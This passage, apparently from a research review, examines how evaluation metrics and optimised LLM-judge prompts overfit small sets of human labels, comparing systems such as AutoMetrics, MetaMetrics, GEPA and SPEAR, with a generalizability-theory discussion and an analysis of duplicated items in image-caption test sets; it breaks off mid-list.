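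The method's report may not reveal this overfitting. With 37 labels, a correlation above about 0.32 counts as significant, and the best of 30 useless metrics usually exceeds that. If the significance test uses the training labels, a mixture that correlates at 0.58 will pass easily. Five lucky metrics chosen from 30 would have about 26%, 22%, 19%, 17% and 16% of the total weight. In the sample report on travel planning that Ryan and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the shares are 24.8%, 20.4%, 19.5%, 17.8% and 17.5%. Five good metrics could easily produce the same pattern, so the shares are not evidence either way.

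AutoMetrics also uses the training labels more than once. To choose the examples for one judge's prompt, it tries five random sets of rated outputs and keeps the set that brings the judge's scores closest to the training labels. The regression then weights this judge by its agreement with the same labels, some of which are in the judge's prompt, so the judge is likely to receive too much weight.

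### Agreement on the five datasets

Ryan and colleagues measured Kendall's tau on separate test labels, and each figure in the table is the average of five runs. The "plain judge" is a language model given the same instructions as the human raters. The "best existing metric" is the one that agreed most closely with a separate set of validation labels. For MetaMetrics, a system by Winata and colleagues, Ryan's team trained a boosted-tree model on the system's component metrics.

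| Dataset | Items | Best existing metric | MetaMetrics | Plain judge (GPT-4o-mini) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) | Plain judge (Qwen3-32B) | AutoMetrics (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval (simplified sentences) | 360 | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) | 20,324 | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| EvalGen (product descriptions) | 100 | 0.193 | -0.214 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
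| RealHumanEval (code suggestions) | 5,204 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| CoGym (travel plans) | 72 | 0.074 | -0.119 | 0.199 | -0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics beat the plain judge and the best existing metric on every dataset. Its advantage was clearest on EvalGen, where it scored 0.382 against 0.272, a 40% improvement (the paper's headline figure is 33.4%, which does not match its table). On CoGym, AutoMetrics used 37 labels and a regression but scored only 0.012 higher than DnA-Eval (0.353), in which a language model generates three criteria and their weights without any human ratings.

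With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics scored -0.034 on CoGym, well below the plain judge's 0.199. The method and labels were the same as for Qwen3-32B, so a team with 37 labels can't count on getting Qwen3-32B's better result. On HelpSteer2, AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini also scored slightly below the best existing metric.

All of these results are uncertain because the datasets are small. CoGym has 72 travel plans, of which 37 were used for training, leaving 35 for validation and testing combined. Even if all 35 were test items, tau would have a standard error of about 0.12. The paper's margins of error cover only the variation between repeat runs, not this sampling error. For the best existing metric, which hardly changes from run to run, the stated margin is ±0.00 on every dataset.

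MetaMetrics scores -0.214 on EvalGen and -0.119 on CoGym. A model that has learned only noise should score about zero on fresh labels, so the negative scores are probably partly due to an unlucky test set. The failure to score above zero is easier to explain, because boosted trees can fit a few dozen labels almost perfectly, and several of MetaMetrics' usual components, including BLEU, need reference texts that these two datasets lack.

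### Adding existing metrics to a small training set

Ryan and colleagues also compared three versions of the candidate pool. The table gives Kendall's tau on the validation labels, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, up to 30 candidates, and five metrics in the final mixture.

| Dataset | Existing metrics only | Generated metrics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGym | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |
| EvalGen | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
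| SimpEval | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |

On CoGym and EvalGen, the two smallest training sets, adding the existing metrics lowered agreement. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these metrics are noisy predictors on tasks they were not designed for, and that some correlate with a few dozen labels by chance. The number of candidate metrics matters less here than their quality. Cutting the pool from 30 to 17 lowers the highest correlation that arises by chance only from 0.34 to 0.30.

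A simple model shows how useless metrics displace good ones. Suppose that each of the 17 generated metrics has a true correlation of 0.15 with quality, while the 13 existing metrics are unrelated to it. With 37 training labels, the five metrics with the strongest correlations in the training data will include 1.3 unrelated ones on average. That number falls to 0.6 with 80 labels, 0.2 with 160, and almost zero with 640. Unrelated metrics get in partly because an existing metric can have a positive or a negative weight, so a strong chance correlation in either direction is enough to select it.

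Mixing several metrics did not help on every dataset. A single metric did slightly better than the default five on HelpSteer2 (0.393 against 0.387) and CoGym (0.356 against 0.329). On EvalGen it did much worse (0.353 against 0.474), and its results varied far more from run to run. Averaging five metrics seems to protect against relying on a single bad one.

The gap between these validation scores and the test scores is uncertain because Ryan and colleagues do not say which pool of metrics the test runs used. By default, AutoMetrics uses only generated metrics when it has fewer than 80 labels, and the sample reports for EvalGen and CoGym in the paper's appendix list only generated ones. But the travel-planning illustration includes a reward model from the bank. If the test runs used only generated metrics, agreement fell from validation to test by 0.12 on EvalGen and 0.07 on CoGym. If they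 also used metrics from the bank, it fell by 0.09 on EvalGen and rose by 0.04 on CoGym.

The drop on EvalGen appears either way, but only 43 items remained for validation and testing. If they were divided about equally, each tau has a standard error of almost 0.2, so the drop could easily be noise. These differences would also exclude most of the overfitting, because the weights came from the training labels and the validation labels influenced only settings such as the number of metrics to keep.

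### Are 80 labels enough?

Ryan and colleagues tested how many labels AutoMetrics needs by training it on 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 labels, and for two of the datasets also on 320 and 640. They measured agreement on the full test set each time. Average agreement rose at first and levelled off at about 80 labels, so they advise that 80 to 100 examples are enough.

The experiment used SimpEval, HelpSteer2 and RealHumanEval, because only these were large enough. The bank contains metrics designed for the first two tasks, so RealHumanEval was the only unfamiliar task. AutoMetrics is meant for new tasks with few ratings. EvalGen and CoGym are closer to that situation, but they were too small to include.

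Agreement can level off at a low value. In the main comparison, AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B reached a tau of only 0.145 on RealHumanEval. With 80 labels, the best of 30 useless metrics would reach about 0.16 on the training labels by chance. A team with 80 such labels could therefore build a metric as good as this method allows and still need further labels to tell whether it was better than a useless one.

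The plateau fits the simple model above, in which most of the useless metrics have dropped out of the top five by 80 labels. Once the right metrics are in the mixture, more labels only refine weights that are already nearly equal. Ryan and colleagues think better ways of generating or combining metrics might still benefit from more data.

AutoMetrics attributes most of the loss below 80 labels to the instability of regression on so few points. With 10 or 20 labels on RealHumanEval, generated metrics alone did better than the full pool, as they had on EvalGen and CoGym. With more labels, the full pool levelled off at higher agreement on all three datasets. AutoMetrics therefore uses only generated metrics when a user supplies fewer than 80 labels. This limits the candidates to those most likely to be relevant, but the best of 17 useless metrics would still be hard to distinguish from a good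 one.

### MetaMetrics with more labels

Winata and colleagues had far more labels for most of their tasks, so their results help to separate the effect of scarce labels from the effect of mixing metrics. One of their two methods for finding weights, Bayesian optimisation, starts with five sets of weights and then tries 100 more, or 40 more for question answering. It often gives weight to only a few metrics, and when two metrics are nearly the same it tends to drop one, which PLS would not do.

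Their second method is XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that Ryan and colleagues used for their comparison. It adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The result can depend on combinations of metrics, for example by using one metric only when another is low, but this flexibility also lets it fit chance patterns. To reduce the number of metrics, Winata and colleagues train XGBoost on all of them, remove the least important one and repeat. They keep the version that does best in cross-validation, which scores a model on parts of the training data that it was not fitted to.

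The table shows results without this pruning. The translation figures are averages of several correlations with human ratings, and the rest are Kendall's tau.

| Task | Labels for tuning | Best single metric | Equal weights | Bayesian optimisation | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT23) | 150,343 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Natural Questions | 4,528 | 0.517 | 0.425 | 0.518 | 0.543 |
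| TriviaQA | 2,906 | 0.435 | 0.405 | 0.448 | 0.471 |
| NarrativeQA | 150 | 0.586 | 0.564 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| SemEval | 90 | 0.521 | 0.487 | 0.464 | 0.486 |

In translation, searching for weights with 150,343 labels gained almost nothing over weighting every metric equally. The candidates were mostly strong metrics built for translation, so few were bad enough to exclude. In question answering, the pool was more mixed, and XGBoost clearly beat equal weights on the two datasets with thousands of labels. Labels seem to be most useful for deciding which metrics to leave out, and chance correlations distort that decision when labels are few.

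On SemEval, with only 90 labels, ROUGE beat every mixture. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer and needs no tuning. The closest mixture, XGBoost restricted to five metrics, reached 0.513. The comparison slightly favours ROUGE, because it is the best of many single metrics on the test data.

Bayesian optimisation probably chose some of the metrics in its SemEval mixture because they correlated with the labels by accident. The task requires reasoning about a short text, yet five of the twelve scores rate computer code, including its readability and style. They came from a reward model that produces many separate scores. With 4,528 labels for Natural Questions, the same search chose four scores, none of them about code. More labels did not always prevent the mistake, since the TriviaQA mixture also included one code score. Ryan and colleagues recommend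 that people who know the task review the chosen metrics and remove those that correlate by accident, which could have eliminated the code scores here without more labels.

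## How do optimised judge prompts memorise labelled examples, and how much agreement is lost on fresh ones?

A regression can only reweight scores from other metrics, but a search over judge prompts can write the answers to particular dev items into the metric itself. How often this happens depends on what the optimiser is given. The loss of agreement is harder to estimate because few studies have scored an optimised judge prompt on fresh labels. Most of the figures come from task prompts, which tell a model how to do a job, such as solving a maths problem, rather than how to grade the result.

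### One round of a reflective optimiser

A reflective optimiser such as GEPA has a language model revise a prompt after reading its mistakes. On a judge, one round goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its population and runs the judge with it on a few labelled outputs. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, used four at a time.
2. For each output, GEPA records the text, the judge's reasoning and verdict, and the human label.
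3. A language model reads the current prompt and these records, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few outputs. If the score rises, GEPA also scores the prompt on a separate set of validation items and adds it to the population.

To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA compares its candidate prompts on each validation item. It keeps every prompt with the best score so far on at least one item, and favours those that lead on many. This preserves variety because a prompt that solves one unusual case is kept even if its average is poor, but a prompt that gets one item right by luck is kept too. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation items.

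Suppose the judge grades product descriptions, and it passed a description of a kettle that people failed because it promised a boiling time the manufacturer never gave. The language model could add any of these lines to the prompt:

- Fail any description that states a fact missing from the specification.
- Fail any description that gives a boiling time.
- Example: the description of the 1.7-litre kettle should fail.

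Each line corrects the verdict on the kettle, so each gets the same score on that item. Only the rule about missing facts is likely to help with a description of a lamp. Validation items that the language model has not read can reveal the difference, because the lines about kettles don't improve the score on them. But the model often rewrites several parts of a prompt at once, so a useless line can stay in the prompt for the next round if it was added alongside a useful rule.

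### How labelled items get into the prompt

The simplest way for an optimised prompt to memorise examples is to copy them. Gao and colleagues ran the prompt optimiser GEPA on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GEPA used half the problems to write prompts and the other half to choose between them. The winning prompt opens with general advice, then discusses a game in which players remove 1 or 4 tokens. It ends with a complete solution to one geometry problem, including the coordinates of a point, the sum 7 + 16 = 23 and the closing line "Final answer must be 23".

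With this prompt, the solver got 46.87% of answers right on the 2025 contest, against 47.03% with no optimisation, so it evidently ignored the last line. Gao and colleagues conclude that GEPA tends to memorise the training set. They give no dev score for this prompt, so their evidence shows what the prompt contains but not the size of a dev-test gap. The example also shows that memorised text can be harmless, since it took up space in the prompt but did not noticeably change the solver's accuracy.

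Some optimisers insert labelled examples deliberately. MIPROv2, which AutoMetrics uses for one of its judges, can search for the set of worked examples that gives the best score. In *SPEAR*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) left such examples out when they considered MIPROv2 for their own judges, because the label of any item used as an example would leak into the test. SPEAR, the optimiser they built at LinkedIn, is an agent that writes and runs Python code to analyse a judge's errors, then rewrites the prompt. Its instructions nevertheless require every rule to come with examples from the real data of what does and does not count, presented as illustrations of general rules. They also ban phrases such as "for this dataset". The ban encourages general wording, but it removes a clue that would help a reader recognise copied items.

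Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, instead told their optimiser, RFDPO, not to reuse the scenario of any item it had read, even with new characters. It could invent examples, but was told to prefer an abstract rule with no example to a disguised copy.

A ban on copying does not prevent narrow rules. One of the LinkedIn judges checks whether a recruiting assistant has correctly extracted the job location from a recruiter's request. SPEAR grouped the judge's errors and found many that involved phrases such as "within commutable distance to". It wrote a rule that accepts only locations the recruiter stated, and added a separate failure category for invalid commuting constraints. This rewrite raised kappa on the validation labels from 0.574 to 0.712. It is unclear from the rule's wording whether it describes a standard the annotators apply or just suits the requests in these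 batches. The rise in kappa is some evidence for a real standard, because SPEAR had read the training requests but not the text of the validation requests.

An optimised prompt can also encode how common each label is. About 78% of the job-location labels belong to one class, so a judge that always chooses that class has an accuracy of about 0.78. On this task, TextGrad, an optimiser that turns written criticism into edits, optimised for accuracy. Its internal accuracy reached about 0.87 on small samples of validation items, but kappa on the full validation batch was -0.057, below the starting prompt's 0.035. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the majority class. Such a judge may stay accurate on fresh labels with the same mix of classes but become less accurate when the mix changes.

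An optimiser does not have to read the items to overfit to them. Gao and colleagues also trained a prompt writer by reinforcement learning. At each step it produced 16 prompts and received only their average scores. The solver's task was to obey formatting constraints. One early prompt instructed the solver to begin and end its response "as directed", and gave using the same word as an example. After training with a small solver, Qwen3-1.7B, the prompt instructed it to begin and end its response with the same word, whatever the request. Training on scores alone had apparently turned a requirement of some requests into a rule for all. Accuracy on new types of constraint still rose from 24.5% to 32.0%, so a prompt can improve overall while containing an overly narrow rule.

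The searches differ in how much they reveal to the model that writes the prompts:

| Search | What the prompt writer reads | What decides which prompt wins |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Small batches of training items | Scores on separate validation items |
| SPEAR | All training items, plus the labels and verdicts of validation items, without their text | Scores on those validation items |
| RFDPO | All training items, plus each validation item whose result has changed | Scores on those validation items |
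| Reinforcement learning in *p1* | Average scores only | Scores on the training items |

RFDPO can inflate the validation score most directly, because its prompt writer reads many of the items later used to select the prompt.

### A judge prompt tuned on 540 labels

The clearest measurement on a judge comes from Kochelka and colleagues, whose DeepSeek judge had a weighted kappa 0.205 lower on held-out labels than on the labels used for tuning. The judge scored, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a sentence in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian expressed a set of given facts. Kochelka and colleagues do not say how much of the prompt revision was automated, so this may not be a case of purely automatic search. However, annotators labelled the 108 held-out items after the prompt was final, so those labels could not have influenced it.

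Four other judges used the same final prompt on the same items:

| Judge | Kappa, tuning | Kappa, held-out | Exact matches, tuning | Exact matches, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low reasoning effort) | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
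| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

If the prompt had stored the human labels of particular items, every judge given the prompt should have done better on the tuning items than on the held-out ones, but the other four judges did not. The prompt may instead have stored corrections to DeepSeek's own mistakes. A judge that did not make those mistakes would gain nothing from the corrections on the tuning items, so its agreement would not drop on new ones.

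The text of the prompt fits this account. Seven of its eight worked examples explain why a sentence deserves a 5, for instance by telling the judge not to deduct points for absurd facts or for names left in Czech. DeepSeek scored the tuning items lower on average than people did, so these examples look like corrections for excessive strictness. The prompt also explains how to read individual relations, such as the direction of "riverFlowingThrough". The paper does not say whether the eight examples came from the tuning items. Even if they all did, eight items out of 540 could not account for a drop of 0.205, so narrow corrections are a more likely cause than copied answers.

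Chance could explain part of the drop. If weighted kappa varies about as much as an ordinary correlation, the difference between the two samples has a standard error of roughly 0.09, and the drop is a little over two standard errors. Variation between repeated runs is a weaker explanation. Kochelka and colleagues ran DeepSeek twice more on the 540 items with the same prompt and got kappas of 0.592 and 0.568, either of which would make the gap larger.

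The choice of items is a more serious complication. Most outputs were good, so a random sample would have contained few low scores. Kochelka and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek with an initial prompt and aimed to pick equal numbers of outputs that it scored 1, 2 to 4, and 5. Outputs scored 1 were scarce, so the tuning sample had 66 of them, along with 218 scored 2 to 4 and 256 scored 5. The held-out sample followed the same design, but the paper does not report its mix. If it happened to contain more outputs that DeepSeek had misjudged, DeepSeek's kappa would fall while the other judges' stayed about the same, so the observed pattern could arise without overfitting.

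DeepSeek may also be a weaker judge for this task, since it had the lowest kappa on the tuning items too. The initial prompt's agreement on both samples is missing. If that prompt also scored about 0.35 on the held-out items, the revisions did not improve DeepSeek's agreement on new items. If it showed the same gap of 0.205 between the samples, the samples differ for DeepSeek and the revisions did not cause the gap.

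Kochelka and colleagues asked whether language models express false facts less faithfully than true ones, and the size of the effect depended on the judge. The penalty for false facts was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as judge and 0.049 with Kimi. A team with only DeepSeek and the tuning labels would have reported the larger figure, which is more than three times Kimi's. DeepSeek might have exaggerated the effect with any prompt, so the discrepancy comes from relying on a poor judge and not necessarily from overfitting.

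### A gap between two halves of the same batch

SPEAR seems to provide a more extreme case. One LinkedIn judge checks whether the recruiting assistant extracted the employment type correctly. With SPEAR's final prompt, the judge's kappa was 0.820 on 65 "dev" items and 0.377 on 65 "test" items.

However, both sets came from the batch that SPEAR had used to select prompts. Lu and colleagues describe splitting this 130-item validation batch at random and scoring the final prompts again on each half. Any overfitting to the batch would inflate both scores, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The gap shows how much kappa can differ between two small sets of items used the same way in the search.

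The other results from this split support that reading. The table gives kappa on the "dev" half minus kappa on the "test" half.

| Judge's task | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound inference | -0.08 | -0.14 | -0.10 |
| Job location | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Employment type | +0.44 | -0.21 | +0.33 |

All three optimisers' prompts did better on the "test" half for unsound inference and worse on it for job location, so the halves evidently differ in difficulty. Lu and colleagues put the uncertainty of kappa in a single run at about ±0.17 with roughly 130 items, which implies about ±0.24 for each half and ±0.34 for the difference between them. A gap of 0.44 is outside this range, but it is also the largest of nine. The paper describes it in one place as a possible sign of overfitting and in another as an accident of a small dataset, and the design of the split favours the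 second explanation.

The main SPEAR results on these judges also come from the selection batch. Over seven runs, SPEAR's kappa for job location averaged 0.483, against 0.260 for GEPA. One run reached 0.76. If a team reported only the best prompt from several runs, the winner's curse would further inflate a score that selection had already inflated.

A separate test shows that reading errors closely can produce rules that work on new items. On Banking77, a task prompt sorts customers' questions into 77 categories. SPEAR raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.927 on about 231 examples that no optimiser had used, while GEPA reached 0.816 and a version of MIPRO that only changed instructions fell to 0.753. SPEAR's advantage came from tabulating the categories the model confused, which led to clearer definitions of them. Lu and colleagues do not report the corresponding dev scores, so the dev-test gap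 is unknown.

### Gaps that appear without any optimisation

Even an untuned prompt can perform differently on two sets of labels. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures this for models that decide whether a bibliography entry is real or invented, much as a judge gives a pass or fail verdict. The public data consist of 1,119 dev entries and 831 test entries. To keep the sets separate, no invented entry in one is a modified version of a paper that appears as a real entry in the other.

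Twelve language models used the same fixed prompt. Excluding one model with many failed responses, ten of the remaining eleven wrongly flagged a larger share of real entries on the test set than on the dev set. The largest increase was 8.2 percentage points, for Qwen3-235B. If a team had optimised that model's prompt on the dev entries, it might have blamed the whole increase on overfitting. The team could avoid this mistake by also scoring the starting prompt on both sets and checking whether the optimised prompt improves on it by as much on the test set as on the dev set.

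Kim and colleagues found that smaller verifier models with optimised prompts still flagged many real citations and did not match the best models. Much of a judge's disagreement with people may come from the model itself, and no prompt will remove that part.

### Gains on validation and test items for task prompts

Mitra and Mahmud used RFDPO to optimise task prompts on five benchmarks with two solver models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, counting each of six exam subjects as a separate run. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, so about 66% of the gain carried over. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of these runs, but in three of those 12, the solver answered one fewer test item correctly.

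The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Task | Edited prompts | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA | Remove private details from a request | 2 | +18.3 | +18.4 |
| IFBench | Obey formatting constraints | 2 | +15.0 | +14.3 |
| Hearsay | Decide whether a statement is hearsay | 2 | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME | Solve contest mathematics problems | 1 | +6.2 | -3.3 |
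| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 10 | +2.9 | +2.6 |

Hearsay and AIME account for about nine tenths of the gain lost on fresh examples. On the other three benchmarks, almost all of the improvement carried over even though the validation sets had only 14 to 30 items, so a small validation set does not always lead to a large loss.

Hearsay is the benchmark most like a judge's work, because the model applies a written definition to a case and answers yes or no. With GPT-4.1 Mini, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, or five more correct answers out of 25. On the 49 test items, correct answers rose from 35 to 36, as seven wrong answers became right and six right answers became wrong. The main part of the new prompt is a sensible six-step legal procedure that mentions no particular case, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that it helps mainly with the items used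 to choose it.

Repeated runs gave similar results. Mitra and Mahmud ran the later rounds ten more times with GPT-4o-mini, half with RFDPO's report of which answers each edit had changed and half without it. With the report, validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points and test accuracy fell by 5.3. Without it, validation accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points and test accuracy fell by 5.7. All ten runs used the same first revision and the same items, so they are not independent tests, but they do show that the failure to improve was not due to one unlucky run.

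Copied text does not explain these gaps. Mitra and Mahmud searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences that also appear in the benchmark data. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true-or-false answer template. The search would miss paraphrases, but the instructions also forbid paraphrasing. RFDPO can therefore lose much of its gain on fresh items even when its prompts pass a reasonable test for copying.

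Another of their experiments shows how much a prompt can memorise when copying examples raises its score. Using an earlier version of the optimiser on Hearsay, they held out 64 items, and the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47 (73.4%). When they gave the optimiser the same 64 items as feedback, the number rose to 61 (95.3%), which is 21.9 points higher. This was a single run, but both figures come from the same items, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap. A team that scores its finished judge on labels the optimiser has seen could overestimate the judge's accuracy by a similar amount.

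### A large drop that may not be overfitting

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports the steepest decline. On 50 difficult arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 62.4% with the starting prompt to an average of 34.0% over five runs with prompts that GEPA had optimised on 30 training problems. Singh calls this genuine overfitting and argues that a few clusters of similar failures pushed the prompts towards narrow strategies.

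The training scores do not fit that explanation well. The starting prompt scored only 33.3% on the training problems, and in one run GEPA raised this to just 36.7% after its first revision. An overfitted prompt should do much better on its training items than on new ones, but here the accuracies are almost the same. Strangely, the starting prompt scored nearly twice as high on the test problems as on the training problems. The test problems may be much easier, in which case GEPA did make the prompt worse, with little gain in training. Or the starting prompt may have been scored differently on the two sets, in which case there may have been no decline.

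On a set of logic problems in the same study, GEPA's prompts averaged 79.2%, the same as the starting prompt. The drop from 62.4% to 34.0% is poor evidence about how badly prompts overfit until someone scores both prompts on both sets of arithmetic problems with the same program.

### What separates large gaps from small ones

The number of items matters. Gao and colleagues trained their prompt writer on different numbers of formatting requests, keeping the total number of responses per prompt the same. The table shows the gains in percentage points for the solver Qwen3-4B.

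| Training requests | Gain on training requests | Gain on IFBench test |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 38 | 0.3 |

With fewer training requests, the prompt fitted the training set better and helped less elsewhere. IFBench is designed to test types of constraint that the training requests do not contain, which lowers the test gain in every row. That mismatch does not explain why the gap widens from 11 points with 64 requests to 38 with one.

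The result was different in mathematics, where training on all 30 AIME problems did not improve even the training score, but training on two of them raised accuracy on the 2025 contest from 47.0% to 54.0%. Training on the pair also helped on the 2026 contest and on a different competition. Training on a single problem gave 47.8% in one case and 45.0% in another. Gao and colleagues chose the pair because scores on it varied widely between prompts.

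They explain this by dividing the variation in prompts' scores into two parts. For K items and M responses to each item, the expected variance is approximately

variance of scores ≈ average of p(1 − p) / (KM) + variance of true scores

where p is the probability that a given prompt leads to a correct response on a given item. The division resembles the one behind the shrinkage formula for a search's winner, but the noise here comes from the solver's varying responses to fixed items. Taking more responses reduces it. It does nothing about the chance that these particular items are unrepresentative.

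Adding items also reduces the noise, but it can reduce the real differences between prompts too. If one prompt helps with geometry and another with counting, their averages over a mixed set are nearly equal, which gives the search little basis for choosing between them. When Gao and colleagues added AIME problems, the ratio of real differences to noise fell. It stayed about constant when they added formatting requests, because a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others.

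This agrees with the results for RFDPO, which carried over almost fully on IFBench and not at all on AIME. When one instruction corrects many items, such as "list every constraint before you answer", the search can raise its score by finding that instruction. When each item needs something different, the score rises mainly through corrections that fit the dev items. But mathematics prompts can improve under other conditions, since the published results Mitra and Mahmud collect for comparison include a ten-point gain for GEPA on the AIME 2025 test.

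For judges, the equivalent distinction would be between a shared mistake and scattered disagreements, though none of these studies has tested this on judge prompts. If a judge ignores invented facts and people always penalise them, one added rule should improve agreement on fresh labels too. If the judge and the raters disagree for a different reason on each output, a search that reads those outputs can still raise agreement on the dev set by adding a narrow rule for each one. A team could roughly check its labels by scoring a dozen unoptimised rubrics on two random halves of them. If the same rubrics do best on both halves, their advantage comes from something general in the labels. If the rankings look unrelated, the rubrics may be equally good or there may be too few labels to rank them, and in either case a higher dev score would be weak evidence of better agreement on fresh labels.

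## Should a metric carry over to new items, new systems or new domains?

A judge prompt full of corrections for particular dev items will agree less well with human judgements on other items, but this matters only if the prompt will be used on them. A team that tests every new version of a chatbot on the same 200 questions needs a metric that works on those questions, while a team that monitors live conversations needs one that works on new questions. A team that claims its metric "generalises" therefore has to say whether it expects the items, the systems or the domain to change.

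### Facets of generalisation

Psychologists met this problem in testing. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, but also on the question, the marker and the day. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to estimate how much scores vary with each of these conditions, which they called facets. For an evaluation metric, the main facets are the items (such as questions or source texts), the systems that produce the outputs, the human raters, the domain and time.

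Suppose a team tunes a judge on descriptions of kitchen goods that two of its models wrote and one editor rated in January. The judge's accuracy on fresh labels could depend heavily on which facet changes:

| What is new | Accuracy | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other kitchen goods | 0.85 | The rules in the prompt also fit these products |
| A third model's descriptions | 0.84 | The model makes the same kinds of mistake |
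| A second editor's labels | 0.72 | The prompt copies the first editor's dislike of exclamation marks |
| Descriptions of clothing | 0.66 | No rule covers sizes or fabrics |
| Kitchen goods a year later | 0.75 | The company now allows jokes |

The theory also separates random facets from fixed ones. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for many others, and fixed if every future evaluation will use the same conditions. Suppose several systems translate the same n items and one rater scores everything. The variance of the systems' average scores is

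variance = σ²_s + σ²_si/n + σ²_sr + σ²_e/n

Here σ²_s comes from overall differences between systems, σ²_si from systems doing well on some items and badly on others, σ²_sr from the rater favouring certain systems, and σ²_e from everything else. With 50 items and variances of 1, 20, 0.2 and 20, the four terms are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, adding up to 2. If the next evaluation uses new items and a new rater, only the first term carries over, so half of the variance is dependable. If the items stay fixed, the second term carries over too, and the dependable share rises to 70%. The same scores therefore support a narrow claim about these items better than a broad one that covers new items.

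### New items that the metric had already seen

Several recent metrics for image captions are models trained on human ratings. Their developers test them on held-out ratings, which is meant to show that they work on new items. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the test items were new in Polaris, Nebula and Spica, the collections of ratings that developers had used to train the metrics Polos, DENEB and Pearl respectively. They counted a test sample as duplicated if the training set contained a human score for the same caption paired with a pixel-identical image.

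| Training set | Share of Polaris test set | Share of Nebula test set | Share of Spica test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Each collection's training set hardly overlaps with its own test set but overlaps heavily with the other collections' test sets. The overlap extends to the human ratings, since 96.7% of the image-caption pairs found in both the Spica training set and the Polaris test set have exactly the same average rating in both.

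When Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl without the duplicates, its Kendall's tau on the Polaris test set fell from 0.613 to 0.576. Removing data can weaken a model for other reasons, so they also compared the two versions on separate parts of the test set. Training on the duplicates raised tau by 0.064 on the duplicated samples and by 0.012 on images that neither version had seen, a difference of 0.052 (95% interval 0.041 to 0.064). When they instead removed the same number of similar samples that were not duplicates, Pearl kept its advantage on the duplicated ones. That advantage also grew with each pass through the training data, from 0.025 to 0.104, as would be expected from memorisation.

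Half of the Polaris test set was in DENEB's training data, yet the corresponding gain was only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. One reason is that Spica stores each rating separately, so a duplicated pair appeared 6.4 times on average in each pass of Pearl's training, while Nebula stores one mean rating per pair. The type of model matters too. On the same Spica duplicates, a linear regression gained 0.021 from having a sample in its training data, and a small neural network gained 0.084. The share of duplicates therefore shows whether a test uses only new items, but not how much the result is inflated.

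Zhang and colleagues examined four metric papers and do not dispute the results each reports for its own metric, because those results came from test sets with almost no overlap. The problem arises when a later paper compares metrics across collections. For example, Polos serves as a baseline on the Nebula test set, where the duplicates add about 0.017 to the score of a model with Polos's design.

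Even on new items, one correlation can combine an easy ability with a hard one. About a quarter of the samples in the three test sets have the lowest human score, and most of these captions plainly do not belong to the image. Zhang and colleagues show that tau splits exactly into two terms:

τ(all) = w_det × (2 × AUC − 1) + w_rank × τ(above the lowest score)

AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen better caption above a randomly chosen lowest-score one. The weights on tau's two parts depend only on the mix of human scores, and are about 0.46 and 0.54 on the Polaris test set. The leading metrics have an AUC of about 0.96, which contributes 0.42 to tau. A metric with an overall tau of 0.60 therefore has a tau of about 0.33 on the captions that are harder to rank. On the three recent test sets, only one of nine comparisons between Polos, DENEB and Pearl was statistically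 significant. A linear regression on ready-made image and text features did at least as well as all three metrics.

### The same items and new systems

Machine-translation researchers often reuse a test set for years, so the same source sentences come back with each new system. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, take advantage of this by fitting a judge to the test set on purpose. Their Specialist method works as follows:

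1. Professional raters mark the errors in several systems' translations of every sentence in the test set. One rater handles all the translations of a given sentence.
2. A new system translates the same sentences.
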